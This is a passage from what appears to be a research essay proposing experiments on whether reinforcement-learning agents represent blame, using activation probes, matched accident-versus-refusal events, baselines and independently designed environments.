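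To test for blame, researchers could record an agent's activations during pairs of events in which it misses out on the same three points, once because of an accident and once because a partner refuses to help. A probe trained to distinguish accidents from one kind of refusal, such as withholding food, should also work on another, such as failing to clear a path. But the partner may refuse again, so the probe might only be detecting a drop in the agent's estimate of its own future reward. A stricter test would show the agent one stranger refusing to help another, neither of whom it will ever meet. If the agent represents this refusal in the same way as one that harms it, the representation reflects something more general than self-interest.

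Researchers comparing agents from different environments would need to match events by structure and use untrained networks as a baseline, as they would when comparing models trained on different corpora. Agents from the solitary environment provide a further check, because they could still learn that rockfalls are bad and food is good but should not have a concept of blame. If a probe for blame worked equally well on them, it would be detecting something else.

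If the natural abstraction explanation is right, the distinction between cooperation and exploitation should recur in reciprocal environments that look quite different, such as one about sharing heat and one about hunting. A single team of designers could also produce this result by accident. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote the Leibo, Hughes and Vinitsky studies and both Köster studies, and most of them give agents on a grid a beam to use against each other. Separate teams should therefore build the environments without seeing one another's designs, and in some environments agents should be unable to attack and able only to refuse to deal with those who have cheated them.
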